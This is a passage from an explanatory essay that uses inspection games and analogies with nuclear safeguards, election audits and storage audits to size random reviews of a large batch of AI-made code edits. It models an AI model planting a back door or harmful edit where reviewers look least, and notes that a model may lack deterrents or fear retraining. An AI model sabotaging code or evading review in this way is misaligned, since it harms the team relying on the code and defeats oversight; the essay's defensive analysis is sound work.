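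Suppose there are only two edits, one in login code and one in a report, and the reviewer has time to read one of them. A bad login edit would do 300 hours of damage and a bad report edit 100. If the reviewer always reads the login edit, the attacker will use the report, and the other way round. So the reviewer reads the login edit with probability p, chosen to make the attacker's expected gain the same at both places:

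300 × (1 − p) = 100 × p

This gives p = 3/4. The reviewer reads the login edit three times in four, and the expected damage is 75 hours whichever edit the attacker targets. If the reviewer instead tossed a fair coin and the attacker knew it, a bad login edit would do 150 hours of damage on average.

The attacker's best strategy can be calculated the same way. If the attacker uses the login edit with probability q, the reviewer expects to lose 100 × (1 − q) by reading the login edit and 300 × q by reading the report. The two losses are equal when q is 1/4, so the attacker usually targets the report, the less valuable place, because the reviewer checks it less often. This result depends on the model. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports an arms control analysis in which violations and inspections both concentrate in the strata where violations are most profitable.

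The same reasoning works for the hypothetical lot. Suppose that a planted edit would do 10,000 hours of damage at one of the 50 payment or login sites and 1,000 hours at any of the other 9,950. The reviewer has 300 inspections and reads a share f₁ of the first group and f₂ of the second:

10,000 × (1 − f₁) = 1,000 × (1 − f₂)

50f₁ + 9,950f₂ = 300

The solution is to read about 45 of the 50 payment and login sites and 255 of the others, choosing at random within each group. The expected damage is then about 974 hours in either group.

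| How the reviewer divides 300 inspections of the hypothetical lot | Attacker's best target | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Payment or login | 9,700 hours |
| Neyman allocation, with 5 payment or login sites | Payment or login | 9,000 hours |
| Mixed strategy, with 45 payment or login sites | Either | 974 hours |
| All 50 payment or login sites, and 250 others | Other sites | 975 hours |

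Reading all 50 is almost exactly as good as the theoretical optimum and much easier to explain. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) gives general formulas for any number of places with different values. Inspections go first to the place where a violator would gain the most, until the expected gain there falls to that of the next best place. In this example, it takes 45 inspections to reach that point, so a team with time for only 45 should use them all on payment and login code.

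The remaining damage is nearly 1,000 hours because 255 inspections, however allocated, are too few to protect the other 9,950 sites. To halve the expected damage, the reviewer would also have to read about half of those sites.

In Dresher's own game, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer series of periods, and a violator who can watch the inspector chooses when to act. This resembles an agent that opens pull requests one after another and can see which ones people have read. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version in which the penalty for getting caught can vary. If the penalty is zero, an inspector with m inspections left and n periods to go should inspect the next period with probability m/n.

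That rule draws a simple random sample from a stream. With 300 inspections for 10,000 edits, the violator escapes 97% of the time, as before, and on average gains nothing by watching and waiting.

### When the risk of discovery deters

A small chance of discovery can be enough if discovery is very unpleasant. Suppose an attacker gains d if the harmful edit survives, loses b if the team finds it, and gets nothing by behaving honestly. If e is the probability that the edit escapes, the attack has an expected payoff of e × d − (1 − e) × b. Avenhaus shows that the attacker will behave honestly if this is negative, which means

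e < b / (b + d)

If a reviewer inspects 300 of 10,000 sites, the probability e of missing a single bad edit is 0.97, so the loss has to be more than 32 times the gain. If the reviewer inspected half the sites, the loss would only have to exceed the gain.

Ticket inspection works on the same principle. In Avenhaus's model of public transport in Munich, a passenger has nothing to gain from travelling without a ticket once the chance of inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors have to check one passenger in 20.

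Deterrence works better if the inspector announces a strategy and keeps to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In von Stengel's model, an inspectee facing this commitment behaves legally while any inspections remain. A team that employs contractors could therefore publish its sample size and the consequences of planting a defect, and keep only the seed unknown until the freeze.

A contractor might lose a career over a back door, so the threat is probably credible to most people if the team can tell a back door from a mistake. Telling them apart is difficult in a lot that may have 200 accidental defects. Nobody can dismiss a contractor for every wrong edit, and an attacker who can plausibly claim to have made a mistake has much less to lose. Avenhaus also considers false alarms that harm an innocent party. They weaken deterrence because an inspectee who behaves honestly can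 still suffer a loss.

A model may lose nothing if the team finds a planted edit. The team discards the run and perhaps switches to another model, but the model pays no fine and loses no income. With b at zero, the attack has a positive expected payoff at any chance of discovery below 100%. Deutsch and colleagues cite a study of smuggling-type games that reached nearly the same conclusion about people. It found that inspectors would probably have to check everything unless they could impose heavy penalties in retaliation.

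A model with long-term aims might want to avoid discovery, because its developer might retrain or withdraw it. But nobody can reliably estimate that loss, so a team shouldn't count on it as a deterrent when choosing a sample size. A model that follows a poisoned instruction may not weigh the consequences, though the person who wrote the instruction might if they thought somebody could trace it to them.

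### Nuclear safeguards

Three other fields use random samples against determined adversaries with some success. In each, an adversary usually has to tamper with many items to achieve anything.

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 100 grams of plutonium each. A thief has to empty at least 80 of them to steal that much, and a random sample of 36 will then include an empty one with 95% probability.

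The threshold is partly a choice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would need to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. With a 4-kilogram threshold, the thief in the store of 1,000 containers would have to empty only 40, and the sample would grow from 36 to 71.

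The advantage disappears when one item holds enough material for a weapon. Avenhaus and Krieger describe stores of spent reactor fuel in sealed casks. Each cask has 19 fuel elements, and each element contains about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so breaking one seal would give access to enough. To find a single broken seal among 100 with a probability of 5/6, inspectors have to check 84. This is practical because there are only 100 seals and each check takes about five minutes. Finding a single bad edit in the hypothetical lot with the same probability would take 8,334 inspections.

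### Risk-limiting election audits

If an election result is wrong, a risk-limiting audit has a known minimum chance of triggering a full hand count, which would correct it. Like the precinct audits described earlier, it works because the winner depends on the totals. Suppose a candidate wins by 200 votes out of 10,000. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so if the wrong candidate won, somebody must have altered at least 100 ballots. Comparing 300 random ballots with the machine's records will expose at least one of them about 95% of the time.

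In *SOBA*, the initial sample size is inversely proportional to the "diluted margin", the margin as a share of all the ballots, so a smaller margin requires a larger sample. If a candidate won by two votes, one altered ballot would be enough to turn a tie into that win, and the auditors would face the same arithmetic as the reviewer of a bulk edit. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) therefore proposes a full hand count whenever the margin is small enough.

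The same paper proposes that all other races should have some chance of a full hand count, whatever the early checks find. A statewide race with a 1% margin would have a 15% chance. This is an inefficient way to check a result, as the paper acknowledges, but it is simple.

A team could similarly read the entire hypothetical lot with a probability of 3%. On average, this takes the same 300 inspections as the sample and gives the same 3% chance of reading a given bad edit. If harm requires two edits, the chance of reading both is 3%, compared with 0.09% for the sample. But if the lot had 100 ordinary defects, the team would usually read none of them, so a random full reading is useful only in addition to the sample. Anyone who proposes it should also be prepared for 833 hours of work if the full reading is selected.

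### Storage audits

A company that stores a large file with a cloud provider may want to check that the provider hasn't deleted any of it. Downloading the whole file would be slow, so the company asks the provider to prove that it still has a random selection of blocks. *VESPo* (2021) explains that such an audit shows only that a large fraction of the file is intact, and is likely to miss a single deleted block.

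To make a single deleted block harmless, the company applies an erasure code before uploading the file. The code adds redundant blocks so that the original can be rebuilt if some are lost. Suppose it turns 9,500 blocks into 10,000, any 9,500 of which are enough to recover the file. The provider would then have to delete at least 501 blocks to destroy anything, and an audit of 300 random blocks would miss all 501 about once in six million attempts. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) notes that these audits still don't detect small losses, but the company can repair them.

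The code has to withstand deliberate deletion. *Cloud Data Auditing Using Proofs of Retrievability* (2017) warns that some faster codes are secure only against random losses, and that a provider who chooses which blocks to delete may do more damage. The classic Reed-Solomon codes resist this, but the encoding work grows with the square of the number of blocks, so here too protecting against an adversary takes more computation than protecting against accidents.

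### No comparable threshold in code

| Field | Why tampering with one item usually achieves little | When one item is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | A weapon needs several kilograms of material | One container holds that much |
| Election audits | The winner depends on the total | The margin is a vote or two |
| Storage audits | The other blocks can restore the missing one | The file has no erasure coding |
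| Bulk edits | No general reason | One edit can open a login page or delete records |

The harm from stolen plutonium or altered votes depends on the total, and an erasure code can rebuild missing data blocks from the remaining ones. A single edit that lets a stranger log in, however, is harmful even if the other 9,999 edits are correct, and nobody can reconstruct the right version of that line from them. A team can write "at most 1% defective" into its sampling plan, but that tolerance doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do with fewer defects.

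Good design can raise the number of edits an attacker needs. The database rule against mass deletions, for example, forces an attacker to change the rule as well as the program. But that may mean only two edits instead of one, and a sample of 300 would miss even ten bad edits about 74% of the time. It helps more if the rule is outside the lot and the model has no permission to change it.

The nearest thing to an erasure code is a second, independent version of each edit. Suppose that a fixed rule can convert the 8,000 plain calls in the hypothetical lot. A script can compare the model's edit with the rule's output at every one of those sites, and a person can read wherever they differ. All 300 random inspections can then go to the other 2,000 sites, which raises the chance of selecting a single bad edit there from 3% to 15%. (If the rule really does work for all 8,000, the team might as well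 merge the rule's output and use the model only for the rest.)
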